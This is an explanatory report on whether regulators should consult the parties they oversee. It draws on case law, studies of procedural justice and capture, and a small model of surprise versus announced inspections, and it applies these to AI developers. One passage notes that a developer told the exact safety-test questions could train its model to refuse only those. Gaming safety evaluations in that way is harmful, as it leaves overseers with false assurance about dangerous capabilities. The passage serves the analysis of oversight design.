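# Should oversight bodies consult the parties whose conduct they are constraining?

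## What consultation is, and where it conflicts with oversight

Oversight bodies are people and institutions whose job is to constrain someone else's conduct. They include regulators, inspectors, auditors, and company boards when they supervise managers. Each must decide how far to involve the overseen party, the company, organisation or person whose conduct it constrains. The overseen party usually knows its own work better than the overseer does, and it will be affected by the result. But it also has reasons to prefer lenient rules and predictable checks. Courts have dealt with parts of this problem since the early seventeenth century, and it has come up again in the debate over how to regulate companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

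A hypothetical example shows why a single answer may not fit every case. A city wants restaurants to keep cooked food hotter, so it drafts a rule requiring a heated cabinet in every kitchen. Nobody at city hall knows what this would cost, so officials ask the restaurants. The replies are self-interested but useful. Several owners point out that a small kitchen has no room for the cabinet, and that a probe thermometer and a written log would achieve most of the same benefit for much less money. The city changes the draft. Some months later, with the rule in force, the city has to decide whether to tell the restaurants which day an inspector is coming.

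Asking the restaurants about costs improved the rule because it gave the city information it lacked. This doesn't justify telling them the day of the inspection, since they could use that information to change their kitchens beforehand, and the inspector would not see the usual conditions.

### The four stages of oversight

Oversight of this kind has four stages: writing the rule, designing the test, gathering evidence, and reaching and publishing findings. The city could consult the restaurants at every stage, but consulting them would involve something different each time.

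While the city is writing the rule, it asks restaurants what is feasible and how much it would cost, and they answer as a kind of adviser. Designing the test means choosing what the inspector will measure, with which instrument, in how many places, and which reading counts as a failure. A cook may know that food near the serving hatch always reads a few degrees cold, so a single probe there would fail safe kitchens. But consulting cooks about the test can also reveal to every cook in the city that the inspector probes only the front tray.

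A food inspector gathers evidence during her visit, and she depends on the staff to answer questions such as where the log is and who was on shift. Asking these questions is separate from giving advance notice, which means telling the overseen party when, where or how the check will happen. In an unannounced inspection, the overseen party does not know the timing beforehand. Suppose the inspector records chicken at 48 degrees Celsius and proposes to close the kitchen, and the owner replies that the tray was waste on its way to the bin. Asking him before the closure takes effect may prevent a mistake, and it doesn't tip anyone off because she has already written down the reading. But he can still bargain over the wording of the finding or over whether the city publishes it at all.

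General advice on consultation can pass over these differences. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends in its principles on stakeholder engagement that those concerned take part at every stage of regulation, not only in developing new rules. The US government invites employers to comment on proposed safety rules, but it restricts advance notice of inspections. Under the regulations of OSHA (1971), the US workplace-safety agency, even permitted notice normally comes no more than 24 hours ahead. Anyone who gives notice without authority commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both.

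### What counts as consultation

Consultation means asking the overseen party for information or views before acting, without letting it make the decision. The leading New Zealand judgment on what counts as consultation is the Court of Appeal's *Wellington International Airport Limited and others v Air New Zealand* (1993). The case concerned prices rather than inspection, but its definition also applies to oversight. A newly formed airport company had to set landing fees. According to Crown Law's *Q10*, a legal guide for New Zealand officials, the company wrote to the airlines, held two meetings and promptly supplied the further information they asked for. The airlines remembered long discussions over fees at Christchurch and Auckland and expected the same, but the company set its fees fairly quickly. The court found that the airlines had kept silent for tactical reasons and that the company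 had still consulted them.

The Court of Appeal held that consulting people means more than telling them about a proposal, but does not require their agreement. The decision-maker presents a proposal it has not finally settled, gives those affected enough information to respond intelligently, listens to them, and then decides. It may begin with a working plan, provided it is ready to drop the plan and start again. Consultation must be "a reality not a charade", but it has no fixed form or length. One telephone call might be enough in some situations, while others might need years of formal meetings.

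People often use "consultation" for several related practices. In notification, the city only gives out information, for example by posting the finished rule on its website. In their OECD staff paper *Background Document on Public Consultation*, Rodrigo and Andrés Amo accept notification as a first step towards consultation but not as a substitute for it. In negotiation, the city and the restaurants trade concessions to reach a deal, which consultation may lead to but does not require. Delegation goes further because the city hands over the task itself, for example by letting the restaurant association write the rule or certify its members' kitchens. If the city needs the restaurants' consent, the rule takes effect only once they accept it, so they hold a veto.

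In practice, one of these can turn into another. The Netherlands once had many advisory bodies, and the main one included employers, employees and independent experts. Critics complained that the system locked in "consensus" solutions early and reduced parliament's role. According to Rodrigo and Andrés Amo, the government cut the number of boards from 491 in 1976 to 108 in 1993, and in 1997 replaced the rest with a single body for each ministry. Ministries later worried that there were too many again.

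For general rules, the best-known legal form of consultation is notice and comment, which the United States adopted in 1946. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out the steps. A federal agency publishes a notice with the proposed rule or a description of the issues, and lets interested persons submit written data, views or arguments. After considering the comments, it issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The agency may reject any comment, but a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored a major one. Since anyone may comment, the overseen party's customers, rivals and critics can take part too, at least in principle.

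The same statute lets an agency skip the procedure for good cause, including where notice would be contrary to the public interest. For example, a month's notice of a price freeze would give sellers a month to raise their prices. Advance notice can therefore cause the same problem during rulemaking as it does before an inspection.

### Two maxims that pull apart

Lawyers have two Latin maxims for the values at stake: *audi alteram partem* (hear the other side) and *nemo iudex in causa sua* (no one should be judge in their own cause). Together they make up natural justice in English law. *Kanda v Government of the Federation of Malaya* (1962) was the appeal of an inspector who had lost his post without a reasonable chance to answer the case against him. In that case, Lord Denning described the maxims as "twin pillars" and added that they are separate concepts resting on separate considerations.

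The rule against judging one's own cause and the right to a hearing both owe a good deal to one judge, Edward Coke. In 1610 he objected that a college of physicians, which claimed the power to fine and imprison unlicensed practitioners, was acting as both judge and party. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, identifies this as the leading common-law precedent for the rule. Five years later Coke held that the town of Plymouth could not remove James Bagg, a burgess who had insulted several mayors, from his position without first hearing him. Craig, in *Natural Justice in English Law*, treats Bagg's Case as the foundation of the right to a hearing.

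Both maxims are easy to follow in a courtroom, where the accused speaks and someone else decides. They are harder to follow together in oversight, because the overseen party often supplies the facts on which the decision depends. If only the restaurants know what a heated cabinet costs to run, and the city accepts their figure, the restaurants have in effect decided the question of cost. The city should ask them under the first maxim and should not let their answer settle the matter under the second, but it may have no other figure to compare with theirs.

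The maxims also differ in scope. Craig explains that in English common law the right to be heard applies to decisions about particular people, not to general rules. The American right to comment on rules comes from statute. The objection to self-judging applies much more widely. In the Federalist papers, James Madison extended it to legislators who vote for laws that favour their own faction. A restaurant owner therefore has a strong claim to a hearing at the findings stage, with little chance of becoming the judge. At the rule-writing stage, the owner has a weaker claim to be heard and is more likely to end up judging their own case.

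Vermeule calls the second maxim a half-truth, because impartiality is one good among several and people who design institutions may sensibly give up some of it to get expertise. He argues that pointing out a conflict of interest is never enough to defeat an arrangement. One also has to ask whether the conflict is avoidable and, if it is, whether avoiding it would be better overall. He also observes that many agencies write the rules, investigate breaches and then judge the cases. An oversight body can therefore be judge in its own cause too, and the owner's chance to respond is a check on an inspector who is reluctant to admit a mistake.

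### What each side fears

People who favour consultation fear that rules made without it will be ignorant or unfair. Among other gains, Rodrigo and Andrés Amo expect affected parties to contribute expertise, spot practical problems and unintended effects, and test officials' estimates of costs and benefits. The small kitchen with no room for a cabinet is one such practical problem. People may also comply more readily with a rule that they helped to shape and had time to prepare for, which is plausible but hard to measure.

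Opponents of consultation fear two separate harms, that it will warn the overseen party and that it will let that party capture the overseer. Warning invites gaming, which means changing conduct or appearance to do well on a known test without making the improvement the test is supposed to measure. A restaurant games an inspection if it scrubs its kitchen the night before an announced visit and lets it get dirty again by the weekend. Buying a better refrigerator because an inspector is coming is not gaming, since the food will still be safer the following month. Whether notice does harm depends on which response is more common. Knowing what a test covers can be as useful for gaming as knowing its date. Cooks who learn that the inspector checks the front tray can keep that one tray hot every day of the year, and an unannounced visit will not catch them.

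Capture is harder to define, partly because people use the word for almost any outcome that an industry likes. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reserves it for cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It would not be enough that the restaurants were pleased with the hygiene rule. Anyone who alleges capture must offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

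The standard is strict because the usual evidence is only suggestive. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the railroads' regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Writers have repeatedly cited his letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only that one observer, who may have had a stake in the matter, expected this to happen.

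*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study of AI regulation by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a looser definition of regulatory capture, which requires only that industry influence produced a policy outcome against the public interest. This includes cases where officials and industry share a background or a set of assumptions, even if nobody planned it. The study also stresses that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. Its definition is probably more useful for deciding whether to consult, because an official who has absorbed the restaurants' outlook over many friendly meetings may write a rule that fails to protect diners even though no one set out to corrupt her. This report therefore uses "regulatory capture" to mean industry influence that turns a policy away from the public interest. A rule that restaurants shaped is not captured if it protects diners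 equally well for less money.

An accusation of capture depends on what "public interest" means. In the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a workable stand-in, the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. It is imperfect, since an industry may have shaped the statute too, but it provides a definite standard for testing the accusation.

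Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. When deciding whether to consult, however, the right comparison is with the rule officials would have written alone, not with no regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible hygiene rule would bring the city a net benefit of 10, that the restaurants' influence reduces the consulted rule's benefit to 6, and that the rule officials would have written alone would bring 3. The consulted rule is weakly captured but still the better choice. If the last two figures were reversed, consultation would have done harm, even though the public would still benefit from the consulted rule.

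### What each kind of evidence can show

No one can observe the same city at the same time under a rule made with consultation and a rule made without it, so the evidence comes from several partial sources. Court judgments establish who is entitled to a hearing and on what grounds, but they don't show that hearings improve decisions. In formal models, economists specify each side's aims and knowledge and work out what each would do. These models can identify the assumptions under which secrecy works better than giving notice, or under which advice from an interested party is useful, but whether those assumptions hold in a given industry has to be established separately.

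Randomised trials come closest to isolating a cause. If a lottery decides which firms are inspected, or how an auditor is paid, later differences in conduct probably come from that assignment. But the results apply directly only to the place and industry where the trial ran, and rules are far harder to assign by lottery than inspections. Inspection records cover many more sites, and comparing announced with unannounced visits can reveal a gap in what inspectors find. But an agency may choose unannounced visits where it already suspects trouble, which would produce a gap even if advance notice had no effect.

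Studies of rulemaking can trace which comments preceded which changes to a rule. But a change that follows a company's comment may reflect a good argument as easily as pressure, so these studies are better at detecting influence than capture. Case records, from banking or mining for instance, can show who told whom about an inspection and what happened next, in more detail than any dataset. They are a poor guide to how often such things happen, because inquiries are much more likely to follow disasters than uneventful years. Much of the relevant conduct by AI companies is private, and most information about industry influence never becomes public, so Wei and colleagues relied on 17 interviews with policy experts, supplemented by public documents.

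## The legal and moral case for hearing the overseen party

A food inspector who is about to close a kitchen could have three reasons to hear the owner first. The owner stands to lose his income, and closing the kitchen without listening to him may be disrespectful. He may know something the inspector doesn't, for instance that the chicken was about to be thrown away. He may also follow the rules more willingly afterwards if he thinks she treated him fairly. These reasons often lead to the same conclusion, but they depend on different facts, so someone who rejects one can still accept the others.

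If the reason for a hearing is respect, the owner deserves one even when nothing he could say is likely to change the outcome. Jerry Mashaw, an American administrative lawyer, called this a dignitary theory of fair procedure. Officials who impose a serious loss on people without hearing them treat them as things to manage, not as people who can give and weigh reasons. The theory fits a cook who owns his restaurant better than a multinational. A company has no dignity to injure, so its claim has to come from the people behind it, and a loss spread over thousands of shareholders usually hurts each of them very little.

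Accuracy is a better reason for hearing large companies, since they often hold information that nobody else has. But it supports a hearing only where the hearing reduces mistakes, which depends on how honestly the company answers and whether the overseer can check. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) describes how inspectors of Australian nursing homes checked in the late 1980s. They discussed their first ratings with the staff and sometimes went back to the home for more information when the staff disputed one, so an objection could lead them to re-examine the evidence, not just to raise the rating.

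The claim about compliance is a prediction, so researchers can test it with data. If they found that fair treatment had no effect on conduct, the owner might still deserve a hearing on one of the other grounds.

### Legitimacy and the public's claim

Political scientists sort these arguments slightly differently, by what makes a decision legitimate. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which a decision gains by reflecting what the governed want, from output legitimacy, which it gains by solving their problems. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between the two, including whether officials are competent, accountable and open, and whether people with an interest in the matter can reach them. A hygiene rule has input legitimacy if voters elected a council that promised it, output legitimacy if fewer diners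 fall ill, and throughput legitimacy if the city publishes the draft, reads the replies and gives its reasons.

Consulting an overseen party mostly adds throughput legitimacy. It adds little input legitimacy, because restaurant owners are not a representative sample of the city. Schmidt also argued that strong public support can partly make up for a disappointing policy, and good results for thin participation, but a well-run process can't make up for a bad policy. A corrupt or biased process, however, can discredit a policy that is otherwise popular and effective. A city that listens only to the restaurants may therefore end up with a less legitimate rule than if it had consulted nobody.

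People who defend consultation often appeal to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which Robert Dahl discussed in *After the Revolution?* (1970). But this principle gives the public at least as strong a claim as the company. A hygiene rule might require a restaurant to buy a thermometer, while without the rule a diner might spend a week in hospital, and there are many more diners than restaurants. The company therefore can't use the principle to justify a private meeting.

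The company can reply that the rule binds it as well as affecting it, since the city will fine restaurants that break the rule but not diners. Some philosophers base the right to participate on being subject to coercion, not on being affected. The reply seems convincing at the findings stage, where the inspector accuses one owner and threatens one kitchen. It is much weaker while the city is still writing the rule, because officials are then deciding how much protection diners will get as well as what restaurants must do. Even a finding can matter a great deal to other people, such as the residents of a nursing home that inspectors decide not to sanction. Australia's scheme partly recognised this by letting homes take disputes to a review panel on which consumer groups sat alongside industry and government, though homes rarely did so.

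### Does a fair hearing make people comply?

The psychologist Tom Tyler developed the best-known version of the compliance argument in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), using interviews with Chicago residents. He proposed that people judge authorities largely by how they make decisions, and less by whether the decisions go their way. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a guide from CPHLR, an American centre for public health law research, divides this judgment into fair decision-making, where people get a voice and the authority is neutral, and fair treatment, where the authority shows respect and earns trust. In Tyler's model, people who experience this procedural justice come to see the authority as legitimate, meaning that it has a right to direct them, and so obey it even when they don't expect to be caught.

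Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies of the model in which perceived fairness leads people to see the law as legitimate, and legitimacy leads them to comply. Nearly all the measures concerned individuals and the criminal justice system, especially the police. Perceived fairness had a fairly strong correlation of .47 with belief in legitimacy. Legitimacy had a correlation of only .14 with compliance, and fairness a correlation of .10, which means that differences in perceived fairness account for about 1% of the variation in compliance. When Walters and Bolger kept only the studies that followed people over time, they no longer found a direct link from fairness to compliance, but the links from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance remained.

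People who feel fairly treated tend to think better of the authority, but they obey it only slightly more. The correlations also don't show whether feeling fairly treated improves people's opinion of the authority or the reverse. Walters and Bolger describe a study of young men with long records of delinquency in which belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted perceived fairness at 19, and not the other way round. Some people may dislike authority and therefore see whatever it does as unfair.

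Companies could behave differently from individuals. Makkai and Braithwaite ran the first quantitative test on organisations, using Australian nursing homes. Inspectors rated each home on 31 standards of care, on matters such as safety, privacy and health. They inspected 410 homes and returned to 341, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Researchers asked the directors of nursing whether inspectors had been consistent and impartial, whether mistakes were easy to correct, and whether inspectors had listened to them. The researchers then checked whether homes whose directors answered more favourably had improved more between the two inspections.

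There was no clear sign that homes improved more when their directors thought the process fair. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of perceived fairness went with an improvement of 0.15 standards, with a standard error of 0.20. This is compatible with no effect, but also with a gain of several standards between the bottom and top of the scale. Directors who thought the process fair did approve more of the inspection programme. The correlation between perceived fairness and approval was .54, compared with only .15 between the home's latest ratings and approval.

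One component, the closest to consultation, did predict improvement. Homes improved more when their directors felt that inspectors had given them a chance to put their view and had taken notice of it. Makkai and Braithwaite acknowledge that directors who had more say may instead have talked the inspectors into better ratings. They answer that independent raters agreed closely on 50 homes, with reliabilities between .93 and .96. That agreement makes large distortions unlikely, but it doesn't resolve a problem of timing. The directors answered these questions only after the second inspection, and a director who had just received better ratings might well remember the inspectors as good listeners. Inspectors' use of praise also significantly predicted improvement, while the directors' fear of sanctions did not.

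A survey of American environmental managers gave the theory even less support. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie and colleagues (2018) showed the managers short stories about a manager who breaks a pollution rule or does more than the law requires, and asked how likely they were to do the same. About 12% of the managers they reached took part. Those who thought regulators should let people defend their behaviour were no less willing to break the rules, though they were somewhat more willing to add voluntary security around toxic chemicals. Rorie and colleagues suggest that fairness matters mainly where a company deals directly with the regulator, such as after a compliance order. The survey is only an indirect test, because it measured what managers think regulators ought to do, not how regulators had treated them.

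The closest thing to a direct test is a randomised trial in Vietnam, summarised in *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials. Researchers randomly divided 1,200 firms into three groups before the government finished a regulation on hazardous chemicals at work. One group received information about the draft. Another received the same information and an invitation to comment, followed three months later by a report on what had changed. The comparison group watched a video about consultation in general. About a year after the first visit, chemical safety auditors offered to visit all the firms.

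Malesky and Taussig report the results in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*. Firms invited to comment were about 9 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to let the auditor onto the factory floor, from a baseline of 62%. Their measured compliance was 5.5 points higher than the comparison group's 35.4%. Giving firms information without inviting comment made no difference to either outcome. The effect of the invitation was no smaller among the 72% of invited firms that offered no substantive comment, which suggests that the invitation mattered rather than any concession a firm had won.

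The compliance figure needs careful reading because Malesky and Taussig counted every factory that refused entry as complying with nothing. Factories that let the auditors in complied with 61% of the relevant clauses on average. If invited firms were 9.3 percentage points more likely to let auditors in, and the additional firms complied at that average rate, that alone would raise measured compliance by about 5.7 points, the whole reported effect. When Malesky and Taussig instead assigned higher scores to the factories that refused entry, the effect stayed statistically significant up to an average score of 32% and vanished at around 60%. In districts where nearly every factory let the auditors in, the estimate was about the same size, but with only 207 firms it could have been due to chance.

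The trial is therefore good evidence that inviting firms to comment makes them more cooperative with auditors, and weaker evidence that it makes factories safer. Greater cooperation still helps inspectors. But the effect was largest among small and medium-sized firms, which Vietnamese officials seldom consult. A large company that already meets officials every month may not feel more fairly treated after another invitation.

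Whether people see an authority as legitimate depends on what they think of its rules as well as on how fair its procedures are. In an experiment reported in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, unfair procedure lowered ratings of a police department's legitimacy by 0.72 points, while learning that the department punished acts participants morally approved of lowered them by 1.14 points. A company that believes a rule is pointless may still believe so after a fair hearing.

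### How much of a hearing the law requires

Under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much of a hearing someone must get by weighing its value against the burden it imposes. George Eldridge received disability benefits until a state agency concluded that he was no longer disabled. The agency had sent him a questionnaire, collected medical reports, told him its tentative conclusion and let him reply in writing. It offered an oral hearing only after the payments stopped, and Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to one beforehand.

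The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim after considering three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the private interest, the Court noted that Eldridge would get full back pay if he won. It accepted that this could take more than a year, but thought he had other sources of help. On the risk of error, it reasoned that disability cases turn mostly on written medical reports, which an oral hearing does little to improve. Reviewers had reversed between 3.3% and 58.6% of decisions, depending on which cases were counted, but the Court gave these figures limited weight because claimants could add new evidence at each stage. The government's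 interest was in not having to pay for many more hearings, or pay benefits in the meantime to people who weren't entitled to them. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after the payments stopped, a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and the family had to sleep in one bed.

The same steps apply to an AI company. Suppose that a US statute lets an agency order a 60-day delay in the release of a new model if tests suggest that the model would seriously help people attack power grids. Nine days before a planned release, the agency's testers report such a result. The developer must first show that the order would take away something the Constitution protects as liberty or property. It could argue that the order stops it from using a product it owns and could otherwise sell. If the statute instead banned all releases without a licence and left licences to the agency's discretion,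 the developer's claim would be weaker, because it would be asking for a permission it never had.

The private interest is the revenue from those 60 days and the developer's lead over its rivals. A large company faces no hardship like losing a home, and the delay is much shorter than Eldridge's. But if the order turns out to be a mistake, there is no equivalent of back pay. The agency can't restore the company's lead and probably won't have to compensate it for lost sales. The delay could put a small developer with one product out of business.

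The risk of error depends on the evidence. People can dispute test scores and logs well enough in writing, as they can medical reports. The developer is well placed to find mistakes in the scores and logs, such as testers using an early version without the safeguards that customers will get, or counting attack plans as successes when the plans wouldn't work. A written reply is therefore likely to be valuable. An oral hearing with witnesses would add less, unless the dispute was about someone's honesty. To reply properly, the developer has to see the results, which creates a difficulty that Eldridge's case didn't have. If the agency hands over the exact test questions, the developer can train the model to refuse those questions and little else. The agency might instead give a detailed summary and a few examples, and keep the remaining questions for a retest.

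The government's interest includes the cost of hearings, but hearing one company costs little compared with providing hearings across a programme that covers about two million disabled workers. Its larger interest is preventing harm before the hearing is over. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) during that time, no later order can retrieve them.

Suppose a mistaken delay would cost the developer $40 million, and a written reply would cut the chance of a mistake from 20% to 10%. The reply is then worth $4 million to the developer on average. If the release is nine days away, the agency can allow five days for the reply at almost no risk to the public, so it should hear the developer before ordering a delay. If the release is an hour away, waiting five days for the reply could expose the public to harm costing far more than $4 million. The agency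 would then have a good case for ordering a short pause at once and hearing the developer within days. The Supreme Court accepted a similar approach in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), when it let city officials seize and destroy poultry they judged rotten and left the owner to sue afterwards.

The test covers only orders aimed at particular parties. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days before each release, no developer could use the test to demand an individual hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that people affected by a general rule have to rely on the political process instead.

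### Why the right to answer doesn't include a warning

Eldridge had a right to answer the evidence before the agency made a final decision in his case. Companies have argued that they also have rights when an inspector comes to collect evidence. In September 1975 an OSHA inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, Inc., a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused because the inspector had no warrant. The government replied that requiring warrants would ruin surprise inspections, since an employer could refuse entry and then fix or hide violations while the inspector went to court.

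The U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) required inspectors to get a warrant, as Barlow had argued, but still allowed surprise inspections. The Court accepted that employers can quickly disguise many safety violations. But it pointed out that a judge can issue a warrant *ex parte*, after hearing only the inspector, who can then return without notice. The inspector doesn't need evidence of a violation, and can instead show that the agency chose the business under reasonable general standards, such as a neutral inspection plan. The judge thus checks, on the owner's behalf but without hearing from him, that the inspection isn't arbitrary.

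This only partly preserves surprise, because an owner who turns an inspector away knows the inspector will probably return. Barlow received the first court order in January 1976, nearly four months after the first visit. An agency that expects a refusal can avoid this problem by getting a warrant before the first visit.

The Court added that the government could write a regulation expressly allowing inspectors to get warrants without telling the employer. OSHA tried to do this in December 1978 without asking for comments, and a federal appeals court ruled that it should have used notice and comment. OSHA (1980) followed that procedure and published a new rule. Employers could therefore comment on the rule, although they would not learn of a particular warrant until the inspector arrived.

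Mine inspectors don't need a warrant. The federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires at least four inspections a year for an underground mine and two for a surface mine, so operators know roughly how many to expect, though not when they will happen. When a stone quarry in Waukesha, Wisconsin, refused entry, a district court sided with the quarry. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Donovan, Secretary of Labor v. Dewey et al* (1981), reasoning that mining is unusually dangerous and that the statute itself limits inspectors' discretion by fixing how often they come and which standards they enforce. If an operator still refuses, the government asks a court for an order instead of forcing entry, and the operator can raise its objections there.

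Congress backed this up with bans on advance notice. In workplace safety law, OSHA can authorise a warning where it helps, for example so that an employer can remove an imminent danger immediately. Mining law is stricter. It requires frequent inspections without advance notice, as a later appeals court opinion published by FindLaw explains, and it makes tipping off a mine a crime with the same maximum penalties as in workplace safety law. Despite these penalties, staff at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia used to radio warnings underground when inspectors arrived.

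### An EU competition case from raid to decision

European competition law combines surprise inspections with a later hearing for the company under investigation. The European Commission enforces the rules against cartels and abuse of market power under a 2003 regulation, and its case against the chip maker Intel illustrates each step.

In July 2005 European Commission officials arrived unannounced at Intel's European offices and at several computer makers. A company inspected this way receives a written decision stating the inspection's subject and purpose only when the officials arrive. It can challenge the decision in court later. Its staff must answer factual questions, but the Commission can't force them to admit to breaking the law. National Panasonic, which the Commission had inspected years earlier, argued that the Commission should hear a company before ordering an inspection. The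 Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1980 because an inspection only gathers information, and the company will be heard before the Commission finds against it.

In July 2007 the Commission sent Intel a statement of objections, which sets out the alleged facts, the evidence and the legal case. The main allegation was that Intel gave computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all of certain chips from it. At this point a company also gains access to the file of evidence the Commission has collected, including material that helps its defence, but not to other companies' business secrets or the Commission's internal papers. Intel replied in writing in January 2008.

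An oral hearing followed in March 2008. A hearing officer independent of the investigating team runs such hearings and settles disputes about access and deadlines, but doesn't decide the case. Rivals and consumer groups can ask to take part, which partly answers the objection that only the company gets a say. When the Commission later added new allegations, it had to send Intel a further statement, because it may rely only on objections that the company has had a chance to answer. In May 2009 the Commission found that Intel had broken the law and fined it €1.06 billion. The EU's AI Act now gives developers of general-purpose models a similar chance to answer preliminary findings before any fine.

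An oversight body can avoid much of the conflict between warning a company and hearing it by collecting evidence first and hearing the company afterwards. Intel had known for years that its rival AMD had complained to the Commission, but the raid came without warning, and Intel saw the detailed case against it only after officials had collected their evidence. This order works well for past conduct that leaves records, but less well for conduct that continues, as in a restaurant kitchen, because after the first raid the owner knows to be careful for a while.

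The sequence also leaves the Commission as investigator, prosecutor and judge, so a company's real protection against a stubborn case team is an appeal. In Intel's appeal, the EU's General Court struck down the findings on rebates and cancelled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in 2024, fifteen years after the Commission's decision. A delay that long would make a hearing nearly useless to an AI developer whose model is out of date within a year.

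Important conversations can also take place outside the formal steps. In 2006, Commission officials interviewed a senior executive of the computer maker Dell without making a proper record. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that they should have made one, but didn't annul the decision on that ground. Companies in cartel cases can now settle. They see the main evidence early, discuss the likely objections with officials and admit liability in return for a 10% cut in the fine. This saves years of litigation, but the public sees only a short decision and can't easily tell whether officials narrowed the case to get the admission.

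## What formal models say about notice, secrecy and advice

Surprise inspections are not always better than announced ones, even if a warned company cleans up for the day and relaxes afterwards, as lawmakers who ban advance notice expect. A simple model with invented numbers shows this.

### A small model of inspections

Suppose that keeping food hot costs a restaurant $10 a week, and that an inspector who finds cold food fines the restaurant $60. The inspector never misses a violation, the fine is the only penalty, and the owner does whatever costs him least. The city inspects at the rate it promised, even when it keeps the dates secret.

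If the city makes surprise visits once every five weeks on average, the owner faces a one-in-five chance of a visit each week. Ignoring the rule costs him $12 a week in expected fines and complying costs $10, so he complies every week. If the city publishes the date instead, he complies only in that week and saves $10 in each of the other four. Surprise therefore produces five times as much compliance for the same number of visits.

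Now suppose that the city can afford only one visit in ten weeks. The expected fine under surprise falls to $6 a week, so the owner never complies and occasionally pays the fine. With a known date, he faces a certain $60 fine in one week and spends $10 to avoid it, so he complies one week in ten. Surprise stops working when visits are rarer than one in six weeks, because the expected fine is then below $10 a week. With a larger fine, rarer surprise visits would still work. At $120, one visit in ten weeks would be enough. An agency that finds surprise too weak should therefore also ask whether it can raise the fine.

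Many improvements last longer than a week. Suppose the owner can comply by replacing the seal on a hot cabinet, which costs $10 and works for four weeks. If surprise visits come once in ten weeks on average, going without the seal for four weeks would cost him $24 in expected fines, so he always replaces it. If he knows the date, he fits the seal just before the visit and complies for that week and the next three, or four weeks in ten. Notice produces more compliance than it did before, but surprise now produces even more, and it keeps him fully compliant as long as visits average more than one in 24 weeks.

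This happens because the seal is cheap as well as durable, costing only $2.50 for each week of compliance. If it cost $40, each week of compliance would again cost $10. The owner wouldn't spend $40 to avoid $24 in expected fines from surprise inspections, but with notice he would to avoid a certain fine of $60. He would then comply in four weeks out of ten with notice and in none without it.

| Cost of a fix, and how long it lasts | Visits | Weeks in compliance under surprise | Weeks in compliance with a known date |
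|---|---|---|---|
| $10, one week | one in five | 100% | 20% |
| $10, one week | one in ten | 0% | 10% |
| $10, four weeks | one in five | 100% | 80% |
| $10, four weeks | one in ten | 100% | 40% |
| $40, four weeks | one in five | 100% | 80% |
| $40, four weeks | one in ten | 0% | 40% |

In this model, notice works better than surprise only where inspections are too rare, or fines too small, for surprise to deter anyone. When fixes last, notice has a larger advantage in those cases and a smaller disadvantage where surprise works better.

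The advantage of notice depends on the fine being the only consequence of a bad inspection. Suppose an inspector who finds cold food also makes the owner fix the problem on the spot. With the $10 weekly cost and one visit in ten weeks, a surprise visit now produces compliance in one week out of ten, the same as a visit on a known date. With the $40 seal, surprise produces about 31% compliance, compared with 40% under notice. Most of the advantage of notice is gone, and the surprise visit also shows the city what the kitchen is normally like.

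*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) includes this kind of consequence in a model of audits of AI companies. The auditor checks whether a company has removed the influence of people's data from a trained model after those people asked for deletion. A company that fails pays a fine and must then remove the data properly, which makes its product perform worse. Since the audits are undisclosed, each side chooses without seeing what the other has done. The auditor is assumed to know what proportion of the data the company has to remove and how the trained model responds to removal. This is a strong assumption because a real auditor might have to get both facts from the company.

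### Announcing part of the plan

The city can also reveal only part of its inspection plan. Suppose it has 60 restaurants and six inspections a week, which is again one in ten. If it spreads surprise visits over all 60, none of them complies. If it names the six restaurants it will visit, those six comply. If it instead tells 35 restaurants that all six of this week's visits will be among them, without saying which restaurants it will visit, each faces a 17% chance of a visit and an expected fine of $10.29, so all 35 comply.

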